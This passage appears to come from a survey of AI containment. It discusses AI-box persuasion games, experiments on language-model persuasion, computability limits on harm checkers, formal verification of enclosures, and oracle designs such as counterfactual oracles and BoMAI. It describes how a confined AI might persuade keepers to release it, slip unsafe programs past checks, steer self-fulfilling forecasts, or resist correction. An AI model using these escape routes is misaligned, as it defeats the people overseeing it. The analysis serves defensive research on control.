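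These games show that someone who has resolved to refuse can be persuaded by text, at least within a game. Yudkowsky's early wins came against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, because at first he would play only against such people. If a human can sometimes win, a superintelligence presumably could too.

But the games don't show how often keepers would give in, because the players volunteered and there were only five games. Even if Yudkowsky's opponents had been a random sample, his three wins out of five would fit a success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

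The players' motives are also unclear. Hal Finney, a reader of the mailing list, asked in 2002 what the gatekeepers imagined would happen if they changed their minds, and proposed that others question them publicly before each game. Yudkowsky agreed to suggest this next time. The one high-stakes gatekeeper who let him out later said he had meant not to care about the money, because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real motive to win.

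Real stakes would give a keeper stronger reasons both to refuse and to release the AI. A laboratory's keeper has far more to lose than a player's $5,000 if a dangerous AI gets out, but a real AI can also offer real cures. A keeper who comes to believe that release is best has no reason left to refuse, while a player who is persuaded of the same thing still has money riding on refusal.

Yudkowsky refused to publish the conversations because he thought readers would say they wouldn't have been convinced, and would then find it easier to believe that it couldn't happen to them. That concern is fair, but without the conversations no one can check whether the winning argument would work outside a game. For example, an AI player might argue that being released in the game would alert the public to a real danger. This could persuade a gatekeeper who worries about AI, but it would be no reason to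 release a real AI.

### What controlled experiments have measured

Experiments on persuasion have larger samples and published methods, though they measure changes in opinion, not whether a keeper would release an AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a language model instructed to argue for one side. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. GPT-4o moved people 2.9 percentage points further in conversation than with a fixed message, or 41% more, which implies that the fixed message moved them by about 7 points. On these figures, a keeper who reads the AI's output but never replies would avoid less than a third of the effect.

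The most demanding test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI, and rated the policy again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition and canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The best performers could win £1,000.

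| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI's own effect was therefore about 13 points. Among people who had initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the groups of human persuaders. The debaters then had two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They showed no statistically detectable improvement, and the AI still led by about 4 points.

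The AI's lead over expert human debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write messages as short and as slow as theirs. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people mostly could not tell which claims were false. A laboratory could easily impose the same limits, but they only brought the AI down to the level of expert humans.

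In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by about 21 pence. So the AI's advantage held for a small real action as well as for stated opinions.

Most of the effect didn't last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This would reassure a laboratory whose keepers must wait before acting on a conversation. It doesn't help if the keeper can release the AI during the conversation, because the effect then only has to last until the keeper acts.

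*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) gives some evidence against the idea that an AI could gradually persuade keepers it works with every day. Eight weeks of covert persuasion about universal basic income would have changed the vote by an estimated 1 percentage point, which the experiment could not distinguish from zero. A single open conversation, in which the AI argued against the person's existing view, would have changed it by an estimated 21 points. This suggests that keepers should worry more about a direct plea than about passing hints, at least if the AI is no better at hinting than this one.

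### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

The people in these experiments had agreed to chat about policies on which reasonable people differ, and they lost nothing by changing their answers. Even the donors gave away at most a pound. A keeper, by contrast, has been told not to release the AI, knows that it may try to persuade her, and can expect to lose her job if she gives in. Hackenburg and colleagues coached the debaters but not the people they were trying to persuade, so the results don't show how much training would help a keeper resist.

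A chatbot can weaken firmly held beliefs, but not necessarily by much. MIT Sloan reported on an experiment in which a chatbot responded to the evidence people gave for a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief weakened by 20% on average.

The role-plays don't test rule-breaking either. Yudkowsky specified that the gatekeeper has both the authority and the physical ability to release the AI, so a gatekeeper who gives in makes a bad decision but breaks no rule. In a laboratory, a keeper might be able to release the AI without being authorised to, and the AI would then have to overcome her loyalty as well as her judgement.

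An average shift in opinion is also weak evidence about rare events. If a keeper's willingness to release the AI were 2 out of 100, a 13-point shift would raise it to 15. But the AI has to succeed only once. If each conversation carried an independent 1% chance of release, the chance of at least one release in 100 conversations would be 63%. We can't tell from the persuasion experiments whether the real chance per conversation is 1% or one in a billion, because they measured how far people move on average, not whether anyone could be persuaded to do something they had firmly resolved not to do.

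These experiments may understate the danger. The AI usually had about 15 minutes with a stranger and had to argue for an assigned position, whereas a confined AI might talk to the same few people for months and choose its own arguments. None of the models tested was an AI++. The experiments show that skill in text-based persuasion can exceed that of human experts, but they don't establish its upper limit.

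### Learning psychology from data

Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist who replied to Chalmers in 2012, disputed the claim that the AI could find the output that would persuade its keepers. He considered it a fantasy that the AI could work out human psychology from data alone, because he believed that intelligence needs a body and constant interaction with the world.

Language models are a counterexample to the general form of Heylighen's objection. They have no bodies and learned mostly from text, yet they persuade strangers better than canvassers who have had thousands of conversations. A system can evidently learn enough about people to persuade them without having lived among them.

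A narrower version of the argument does hold up. The models learned from text and also from people's ratings of their answers, which is a kind of interaction. The experiments also suggest that the AI won by supplying more claims, not by understanding its audience better. If it had read people's minds in the way Chalmers imagined, it would probably have kept some lead even with short, slow messages, but it only tied with the debaters. Changing the average opinion of thousands of people is weak evidence that a system could predict how one particular keeper will respond to one particular plea, which is a much harder task.

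Heylighen's doubt is also more plausible for an AI that has never seen human text. Chalmers advised keepers to give the AI no information about people for this reason, but developers have trained today's most capable systems on human writing.

### Committees and keepers without keys

Many people first suggest requiring several keepers to agree before the AI is released. This weakens the claim that some output would lead to release, because the output would have to persuade all of them. Suppose the AI has a 10% chance of persuading any one keeper. If three must agree and they decide independently, the chance of release falls to 0.1%. But if they share the same training, read the same messages and trust one another, the first to be convinced may convince the rest, and the chance could be much closer to 10%. If any one keeper can release the AI alone, adding keepers raises the chance, to 27%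 for three who decide independently.

Yudkowsky listed committees among the variants that others might test, but his standard rules allow only one gatekeeper, who may not consult real friends. If the gatekeeper asks for time to think, the AI player may skip over it. A laboratory could let its gatekeepers consult other people and take time to think. One commenter on *i played as ai in ai box and it was generally frustrating* said that if a real AI made a plausible plea, they would think about it overnight and perhaps ask other people.

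Prisons suggest that organisation can help keepers resist persuasion. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread started by Byzantine Laser, a participant pointed out that many prisoners presumably argue for their release but very few succeed, because they face a system of rules, checks and penalties instead of one person. Byzantine Laser added that a guard who wants to help a prisoner knows he still has to get the prisoner past another guard at the front door. The comparison is limited because prisoners are no cleverer than the people who designed the prison, whereas an AI might be cleverer than its keepers.

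An AI can't persuade a keeper who refuses whatever it says, but such a refusal defeats the original purpose. If nothing the AI does could change the keeper's mind, studying it can't help her decide whether to release it, and a benign AI stays confined along with a dangerous one.

The other common reply is that the keepers can't release the AI. Another participant in the thread compared them to prison therapists, who talk to inmates but don't hold the keys. Byzantine Laser similarly proposed giving control of the links to the outside world to people with little or no contact with the AI. The AI would then have to persuade someone it can't talk to, through a keeper whose reports may be dull, sceptical or incomplete. This is a real obstacle, but whoever controls the links will still decide whether to open them based partly on what the keepers report.

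A laboratory could go further and decide never to let anyone release the AI. Chalmers thought that many of the benefits of AI+ might come from giving it access to the world, so this decision could sacrifice those benefits, and successors might reverse it. It would also leave open the route that Vinge described. As one participant in the thread observed, keepers who had no power to release the AI could still free it by running a program it wrote, following advice that looks innocuous, or building something it designed.

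## What computability theory proves about containment

If an AI might persuade its keepers to release it, a laboratory may prefer to leave the decision to a program that can't be flattered or bribed. The program would release the AI only if it determined that running it freely would harm no one. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can determine this correctly in every case. The proof is valid, but it rules out only a perfect test for harmful programs, and an enclosure can contain an AI without one.

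### The halting problem

Some programs halt, such as one that counts down from ten and then stops, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number. The halting problem is to write a single program that takes any program and its input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether that program would halt on that input.

Even very short programs can be hard to judge. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that checks each even number from 4 upwards and acts only if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10¹⁸, but the conjecture remains unproven. Running the program for longer could show that it halts, but could never show that it runs forever.

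A proof can sometimes establish that a program will never halt, which running the program cannot do. For example, a program could search for positive whole numbers that satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*, where *n* is greater than 2, and halt when it finds them. Andrew Wiles proved in 1995 that no such numbers exist, so the program never halts. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the same theorem, which the company's AI model Claude wrote in 11 days.

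Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no single method can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose a program Halts(*p*, *x*) always finishes and correctly reports whether program *p* halts on input *x*. We could then write a program, Contrary(*p*), that runs Halts(*p*, *p*) to check whether *p* halts when given its own text as input. Contrary loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no.

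When Contrary runs on its own text, it stops only if Halts returned "no" and loops only if Halts returned "yes". Halts is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable, meaning that no program always finishes and answers every case correctly, though many individual cases are easy.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program *R* that takes an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. They call the machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm to humans, and otherwise lets it act. The strategy has two parts:

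- Harm(*R*, *D*) returns TRUE if running *R* on *D* would harm humans, and FALSE if it wouldn't.
- Control(*R*, *D*) blocks the program if Harm(*R*, *D*) is TRUE, and runs it if Harm(*R*, *D*) is FALSE.

The proof needs a program that is harmful only if some other program halts. HaltHarm(*T*, *I*) takes a Turing machine *T*, which is an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and an input *I* for it. It has two lines:

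1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Run HarmHumans().

HarmHumans() stands for any procedure that harms people and takes a finite time. The program reaches line 2, and so harms people, if and only if *T* halts on *I*.

Suppose Harm always gives the right answer. Then

Harm(HaltHarm, (*T*, *I*)) = TRUE exactly when *T* halts on *I*.

Anyone who had Harm could therefore solve the halting problem. To find out whether *T* halts on *I*, they would use Harm to check whether HaltHarm is harmful when given that pair. Turing proved that the halting problem is unsolvable, so Harm can't exist. Control can't exist either, because it has to block the harmful programs and only those. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that the containment problem is "incomputable".

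"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" introduces Harm as a procedure that must simulate *R* in isolation, but the proof rules out every method, including one that only reads the code. The proof also doesn't require an intelligent program, since HaltHarm is two lines long.

To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that *R* can simulate any Turing machine, that *D* can include any input such a machine could take, and that *R*'s language contains HarmHumans(). If *R* carried out whatever program it found in its input, no checker could be right about that one *R* for every input. But simulating a program is different from carrying out its harmful last line. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. Such a man could work through *T* by hand without harming anyone when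 he reached the last line.

### Perfect sorting and isolation

To meet the definition of "containable", a gate must block every harmful program and let every harmless one run. A gate that refuses everything takes one line of code to write. It meets the first requirement and fails only the second.

| Gate | Harmful programs that do their harm | Harmless programs it turns away | Can anyone build it? |
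|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | None | All | Yes |
| Admits everything | All | None | Yes |
| Admits only programs that come with a valid proof of harmlessness | None | Infinitely many | Yes, for a harm that someone has defined exactly |
| Runs each program and blocks the harmful operation when it comes up | None | None | Yes, if a machine can recognise the operation |
| Sorts all programs correctly in advance | None | None | No |

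Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a perfect enclosure already exists. Experts test a superintelligence inside it to decide whether to let it out, and the theorem concerns whether they could ever verify that it is harmless.

The proof also relies on isolation at a crucial step. It needs HaltHarm to be harmful exactly when *T* halts, which is true only if running *T* can't itself harm anyone. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by noting that "a Turing machine is isolated from the external world". Without this assumption, line 1 might hurt people while running forever, so harm would no longer imply that *T* halts. A theorem that needs an isolated computation can't show that isolation is impossible. A different impossibility argument, that a useful AI must affect its observers, doesn't involve computability.

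HaltHarm would also be easy to contain in practice. Its harmful step is labeled, so a monitor could let the program run and stop it at line 2 without predicting whether it would get that far. An AI that draws a pump wheel with a hidden flaw never executes an instruction called HarmHumans(), and no monitor could pick out the line of the drawing that will hurt someone nine years later. The theorem avoids this difficulty by supplying the label, but recognizing the harmful step is probably the worst part of the problem for keepers.

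Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in practice people would have to accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. That is fair for sorting as a whole, but a gate can err either by allowing a harmful program or by refusing a harmless one. A gate that refuses every program it can't confirm is harmless makes only the second kind of error, though this reduces its usefulness.

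### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result from halting to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof, which uses the same device as HaltHarm.

Given a program *Q* that calculates tax bills correctly, we can build a new program that first runs *T* on *I* and then does whatever *Q* does. The new program calculates tax bills correctly exactly when *T* halts on *I*, because otherwise it never reaches *Q* and produces no output. A perfect test for correct tax programs would therefore solve the halting problem.

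Alfonseca and colleagues apply the theorem to intelligence itself and suggest that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. The theorem rules out only an automatic test that works on every program, so people may still be able to recognise that a particular machine is superintelligent from what it does.

Rice's theorem covers what a program does, but not how its text is written. As Gumbau Mezquita notes, a checker can decide whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. Keepers can use checks on a program's text to restrict what it does. If a programming language has only one instruction for using a network, they can ensure that no admitted program uses the network by rejecting every program that contains the instruction. This check also rejects some harmless programs, such as those that contain the instruction but never reach it.

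### One program in a finite memory

The theorem is about deciding the question for all programs, but a laboratory has one particular program. For a single program and input, the correct answer is either "yes" or "no", so a trivial program that prints it must exist. The difficulty is finding out which answer is correct, and computability theory doesn't establish how hard that will be.

Deciding whether a particular program halts can be very hard. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, tiny Turing machines that start on a blank tape, write as many symbols as possible and then halt. In 2021 nobody knew the winner among machines with five states, because researchers had not managed to analyze about 40 of them. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, produced a machine-checked proof that the existing record holder, which halts after 47,176,870 steps, was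 the winner.

Real computers also have finite memory, whereas Turing's proof needs unlimited memory. If a machine is closed (it receives no input while it runs) and deterministic (each state always leads to the same next state), it must eventually halt or repeat a state. With *n* bits of state, counting everything that affects its next step, it has 2*ⁿ* possible states, so one or the other happens within 2*ⁿ* steps. A machine that repeats a state will loop forever, so watching for 2*ⁿ* steps is enough to tell whether it halts.

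For a machine with *n* = 3 bits of memory, the check takes at most 8 steps. For *n* = 300, about enough memory to store half a line of text, the maximum is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. A computer that performed a billion billion steps a second would need roughly 6 × 10⁶⁴ years to run that many. If the machine takes inputs, the checker also has to follow every possible input from every state, which takes longer but remains finite.

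If a program's memory is finite, deciding what it will do is possible in principle but hardly any easier in practice. Understanding how the program works does help. For example, a 300-bit counter that counts down to zero takes about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps to halt, but anyone who reads its few lines of code can see that it will.

### Two theorems from 2026

Pérez-Acle proved that a checker that is always right about what programs will do must sometimes take about as long as running them. The checker must determine whether a program will perform a forbidden action, which he calls opening the safe, within its first *T* steps. Running the program for *T* steps settles the question. For any faster checker, he builds a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The program opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing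 if it is "forbidden", so any verdict that leaves it time to react is wrong.

If a checker needs clearly less memory than the programs it judges may use, one of those programs can include the checker and do the opposite of what it predicts. An always-correct checker for every program that could run in a confined superintelligence's memory would therefore need roughly as much memory as the superintelligence.

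These results are discouraging for prediction but rather encouraging for containment. Pérez-Acle points out that, in the worst case, checking a program in advance with a method that is always correct can't be much faster than running the program in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden action if it occurs.

Without a time limit, a gatekeeper who watches long enough will catch every program that opens the safe, but no set of checkable rules can clear every program that never opens it. A confidentiality rule similar to noninterference is even harder to check. It requires a program to publish the same report whichever of two secrets it holds. Pérez-Acle proved that no method can confirm every program that keeps this rule, and none can confirm every program that breaks it. Suppose that with one secret a program publishes a 0 immediately, and with the other it first runs *T* on *I* and then publishes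 a 0. If *T* never halts, the second report never comes and the program has broken the rule, but an observer can't distinguish this from a late report.

Pérez-Acle shows that keepers who admit only programs certified by a sound set of safety rules will exclude infinitely many safe programs, and constructs one. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rules and, if it finds one, opens the safe, which is forbidden. Sound rules can't certify it, because the certificate would trigger the forbidden act. It therefore never opens the safe, and so is safe. Excluding this program is no loss, since it does nothing useful. Someone could attach the same search to the end of a useful program, and the rules would then have to omit that too, but its author could get it admitted by deleting the search.

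Ordinary programs rarely cause such trouble. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test wrongly passed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more caught every unsafe program, whatever its length. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that nothing terrible has happened even though people use smartphones every day without proof that they are safe. But random programs aren't designed to pass the test. A confined AI that writes programs and knows how its keepers check them could deliberately produce the rare unsafe ones that the checks miss, so the worst case matters more to the keepers than the average.

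Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can work if there is a checkable list that contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. Keepers do not have to run every harmless program an AI offers them, so they can make the list as short as they like.

Gumbau Mezquita's theorem is broader but reveals less about containment. He argues that no verifier of a highly expressive AI can be infallible, complete and fast at once. He concedes that an exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed finite system is safe, though this sometimes takes an enormous amount of computation. He maintains that this doesn't help, because an AI that modifies itself may become a different system, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property will still hold after the next modification.

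This overstates the problem if the AI stays within a fixed memory. Its program is stored in that memory, so rewriting the program only moves the machine from one of its 2ⁿ states to another, and the bound covers every version it could become. The bound fails if the AI gains access to memory that its keepers didn't count, but a working enclosure prevents that. Gumbau Mezquita himself lists "AI boxing" among the strategies that give up some generality in return for safety.

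He also argues that one AI can't solve the problem by supervising another. A supervisor weaker than the AI will miss some violations, and one just as capable needs a supervisor of its own. The claim about weaker supervisors holds for those that judge a system from a finite sample of its behaviour, but not for those that check proofs, because a short proof can cover infinitely many cases.

### Haider's broader argument

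Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* adds four limits to the result of Alfonseca and colleagues. Some orders, such as "Disobey this order", are paradoxical. Nobody can write down a complete moral code for a machine to follow. An AI may have reasons to resist correction. And by Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can't in general prove its own soundness, so an AI can't fully vouch for a more powerful successor that it builds.

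Haider concludes from these limits that "complete control" is impossible, defining it as the ability to predict everything an AI does and ensure that it meets safety requirements in every situation. Containment requires far less. A lottery machine can hold its balls even though nobody can predict which one will come out. The paradoxical order and the missing moral code are obstacles to governing an AI through commands and values, which Chalmers would call internal constraints. These obstacles make external constraints more important. Haider's practical advice is to give up on perfect control and put resources into detecting and limiting harm, which is sensible and doesn't depend on the stronger claim in the paper's title.

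In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) defends the demand for perfection. He considers the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and writes that where humanity's existence is at stake "there is no such thing as partial safety". He grants that people can verify a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses. The disagreement is therefore about which systems between that program and a superintelligence can be verified.

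### What people can prove about particular programs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. Somebody writes the property in a formal language, a person or an AI writes a proof, and a small program called a proof checker checks each step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this method suits language models well, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. The checker can therefore be far less capable than whatever wrote the proof, and keepers could accept a proof from an AI they don't trust.

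In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues thought that verification worked only for highly restricted programs, such as those for scheduling trains. Verification has since advanced considerably. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, and Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proofs, as Smith reported in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026).

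The libraries came from a Google project that tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem turned 239 such tests into proofs that each test program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so testing could not have covered them all. In the process, Claude found and patched bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

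EconoTimes also lists the limits of these guarantees. They apply to programs that do one thing at a time, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. They don't rule out other kinds of bug, and for some programs Anthropic could publish only the statement to be proved. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) recommends saying which properties of a piece of software have been proved instead of calling it "formally verified". The definitions and the model of the machine still need human judgement, and a mistake in either can make a valid proof worthless. Keles adds that even the best-known verified systems turned out to have bugs.

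None of this contradicts Turing or Rice, because Claude had to judge only 239 programs, not every possible one. Its developers could also leave out any that proved too difficult.

For containment, the most promising thing to verify is the enclosure rather than the AI. Programs that break out of the software confining them often do so through memory errors. If keepers prove that their enclosure handles every possible input without such an error, the proof holds for any message the AI sends, so nobody has to predict the AI's behaviour. Like a proof of noninterference, this proof covers only what its formal model of the system includes.

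Proving that the AI is harmless is much harder because, although programmers can define a crash exactly, no one yet has a formal definition of harming humans that would cover a flawed pump or a persuasive plea.

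## How much safety a narrower output buys

An AI must release some information to be useful, but its operators can limit how much. An AI allowed to write essays has many more ways to affect its readers than one allowed only to answer yes or no, and counting the possible messages shows how many more.

### Counting the possible messages

Suppose a confined AI can affect the outside world only by sending one of *m* messages, and everything else is fixed, including the keepers' characters and the day's news. Each message then leads to exactly one course of events, though different messages may lead to the same one, so the AI can choose among at most *m* courses. If chance plays a part, each message leads to one set of odds for what happens, and the AI can choose among at most *m* sets of odds.

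Each additional answer multiplies the number of possible transcripts, so twenty yes-or-no answers allow 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. The total is the same if the keepers base each question on the previous answers, because those answers then determine the next question. A 500-word text from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10,000⁵⁰⁰ forms, most of them gibberish. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible messages, which for this text is 500 × log₂ 10,000, or about 6,644.

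| What the AI may send | Possible transcripts | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|
| One "yes" or "no" | 2 | 1 |
| One "yes", "no" or "undetermined" | 3 | 1.6 |
| The first three figures of a probability | about 1,000 | about 10 |
| Twenty answers of "yes" or "no" | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10²⁰⁰⁰ | about 6,644 |

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests the three-answer version. It warns that letting the AI state a probability to three figures raises the risk, but adds that people might then need fewer follow-up questions. One such probability carries about as much information as ten yes-or-no answers, which supports both points. The important quantity is the total information in all the answers that people act on. At one yes-or-no answer an hour, an oracle would need about nine months to send as much information as the 500-word text contains.

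The count also limits how far the AI can raise a risk. Imagine that the keepers sometimes receive a message picked at random from the list and believe that the AI chose it. Their risk of disaster is then the average of the risks that go with the *m* messages. A hostile AI would pick the most dangerous message, whose risk can't be greater than all *m* risks added together. So

risk when the AI chooses ≤ *m* × risk when the message is random.

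With a single yes-or-no answer, even a superintelligence can at most double the risk the keepers would run by tossing a coin instead. With twenty answers, it can multiply the risk by up to about a million, which would turn one chance in a billion into one in a thousand. For the 500-word text, the multiplier is so large that the limit is useless.

Limiting the AI to at most doubling the risk of a coin toss adds little safety if the coin toss is already dangerous. Suppose officers ask an oracle whether the signals on their radar show a real missile attack, and will retaliate if the answer is yes. A one-bit answer could then start a war, because the bound limits how many outcomes the AI can choose among, but not how bad they are.

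Some questions also have more than one self-fulfilling answer. If a trusted oracle announces that a bank will fail this month, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If it announces that the bank will survive, they leave their money in. The oracle is right in both cases, so checking its accuracy would never reveal that it had picked the outcome.

### Safe questions and short lists

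Yampolskiy proposed restricting the questions as well as the answers. His "safe" questions are ones that people could answer without the AI, given time. The possible answers must look equally likely in advance, and the AI's reply must fit in one bit. For example, a scientist has two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and asks the AI which to try first. If exactly one of them works, a scientist who chooses by tossing a coin will wait four and a half years on average. Honest advice would shorten the wait to three years. If the AI is hostile, the wait could grow to six years, but the scientist would still find the cure.

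This proposal assumes that the experts who approve a question can foresee every consequence that matters. Suppose both drugs would cure the disease and pass their trials, but one would cause serious harm twenty years later. A coin flip would pick the harmful drug half the time. A hostile AI that foresaw the harm would pick that drug every time, which is the doubling that the bound allows. The bits also add up over a long series of safe questions, and a run of good answers may tempt the keepers to relax the rules. Yampolskiy hoped only that the protocol "might delay" the harm while people benefited from the AI.

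If people can answer the questions themselves, they can check the AI's answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* recommends choosing which answers to check at random, and only after the AI has given them, so that it can't behave well just for the test. If a thousand such checks find no errors, the keepers can be 95% confident that fewer than about three answers in a thousand are wrong. But the AI may need only one lie to achieve its goal, and if it lied once in a million answers, it would almost certainly pass these checks.

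Armstrong and O'Rourke let their low-bandwidth oracle give longer answers if those answers come from a list on which nothing could lead to the AI's release. Designers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones. The safety of the design depends on that estimate, and nobody knows how to make it with confidence for a superintelligence.

The safety of a short output also depends on the oracle maximizing only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise, it could spread a dangerous message over several harmless-looking ones. Using a fresh oracle for each answer doesn't necessarily prevent this. Suppose designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10. They could get 5 bits from each of two oracles. If they can check and reward the first half before running the second oracle, the first oracle's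 reward doesn't depend on what follows. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle might supply half of a message that frees them both, since some of the 1,024 combinations may be unsafe even if each of the 32 possible halves is safe on its own.

Some questions, such as which research project to fund, have no answer to look up afterwards. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random project from the same list, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. They advise against questions like the one about the bank, where naming an outcome makes it likely. The best questions have the same best answer whether or not the oracle replies.

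### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

An oracle that may answer at length, like the one Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom studied in *Thinking inside the box*, needs some other protection. The companion paper on risks and mitigation argues that a safe oracle should at least be easier to build than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an autonomous AI different values, but they could all accept the same description of a safe oracle as one that stays in its box and answers accurately. This is a good reason to think the oracle's goal is easier to specify. But the argument also assumes that someone can make a machine whose goal is to answer accurately, and the paper calls its own survey of control methods "a generally discouraging exercise".

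The counterfactual oracle, of which the network that forecast company profits was a small example, is an attempt to supply that motive. Its designers occasionally hide an answer from everyone, at random, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic system then waits to see what happens, compares it with the forecast and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads its answer. If *E* is an erasure, then

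expected reward = P(*E*) × (expected score when nobody reads the answer) + (1 − P(*E*)) × 0.

The score follows a "proper scoring rule", under which a forecaster scores best on average by reporting its true expectation. One example is the negative of the squared error.

Suppose that erasures happen 1% of the time, and that the oracle has found a message that would persuade any reader to free it. In 99% of cases someone reads the message, but the oracle has already received a reward of zero. In the other 1% nobody reads it, and the scoring system marks it as a bad forecast. An honest forecast therefore earns more. Influencing readers gains the oracle nothing, because it has readers only when it can't be rewarded. This holds for answers of any length, so the oracle could send thousands of bits.

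The design works only if the oracle can't deceive the scoring system and has no goal except this reward. People must also not seek another forecast after an erasure. If they ask a second oracle the same question and read its answer, the first oracle's forecast will be about a world where somebody read a forecast.

Like the network's profit forecasts, the oracle's answer can turn out wrong once people read it, which is useful when the answer is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating prophecies. For example, the oracle might describe the flood that would occur if nobody read its forecast, and its readers could then build a wall to prevent it. The paper also proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model that the AI uses for planning, so people can read every real answer.

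More recent work tries to keep predictors honest even when people read every answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts without pursuing goals, but concedes that even a pure predictor might in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes training the system on a fixed body of data and never on the results of its own answers, so that a forecast that causes a bank to fail earns no reward for coming true. Developers must also avoid using those results to choose the next predictor, since keeping whichever version had the best record would restore the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

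Two other proposals deal with the forecasts themselves. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) has a predictor report a set of estimates that stays consistent after publication. A mathematical rule picks the set, so the predictor can't choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) has predictors compete for a fixed total reward when they forecast what would follow from each possible decision. Steering people towards an easily predicted decision would then help a predictor's rivals as much as itself. So far the evidence that this works in practice comes from a toy environment.

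### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies a similar idea to an AI that does more than forecast. The AI, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the AI gets zero reward for every remaining step, and the episode ends before the door opens.

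BoMAI is myopic, meaning it tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, and by then it has received all of that reward. Taking over the world would therefore not increase the reward, even if BoMAI could work out exactly how to do it.

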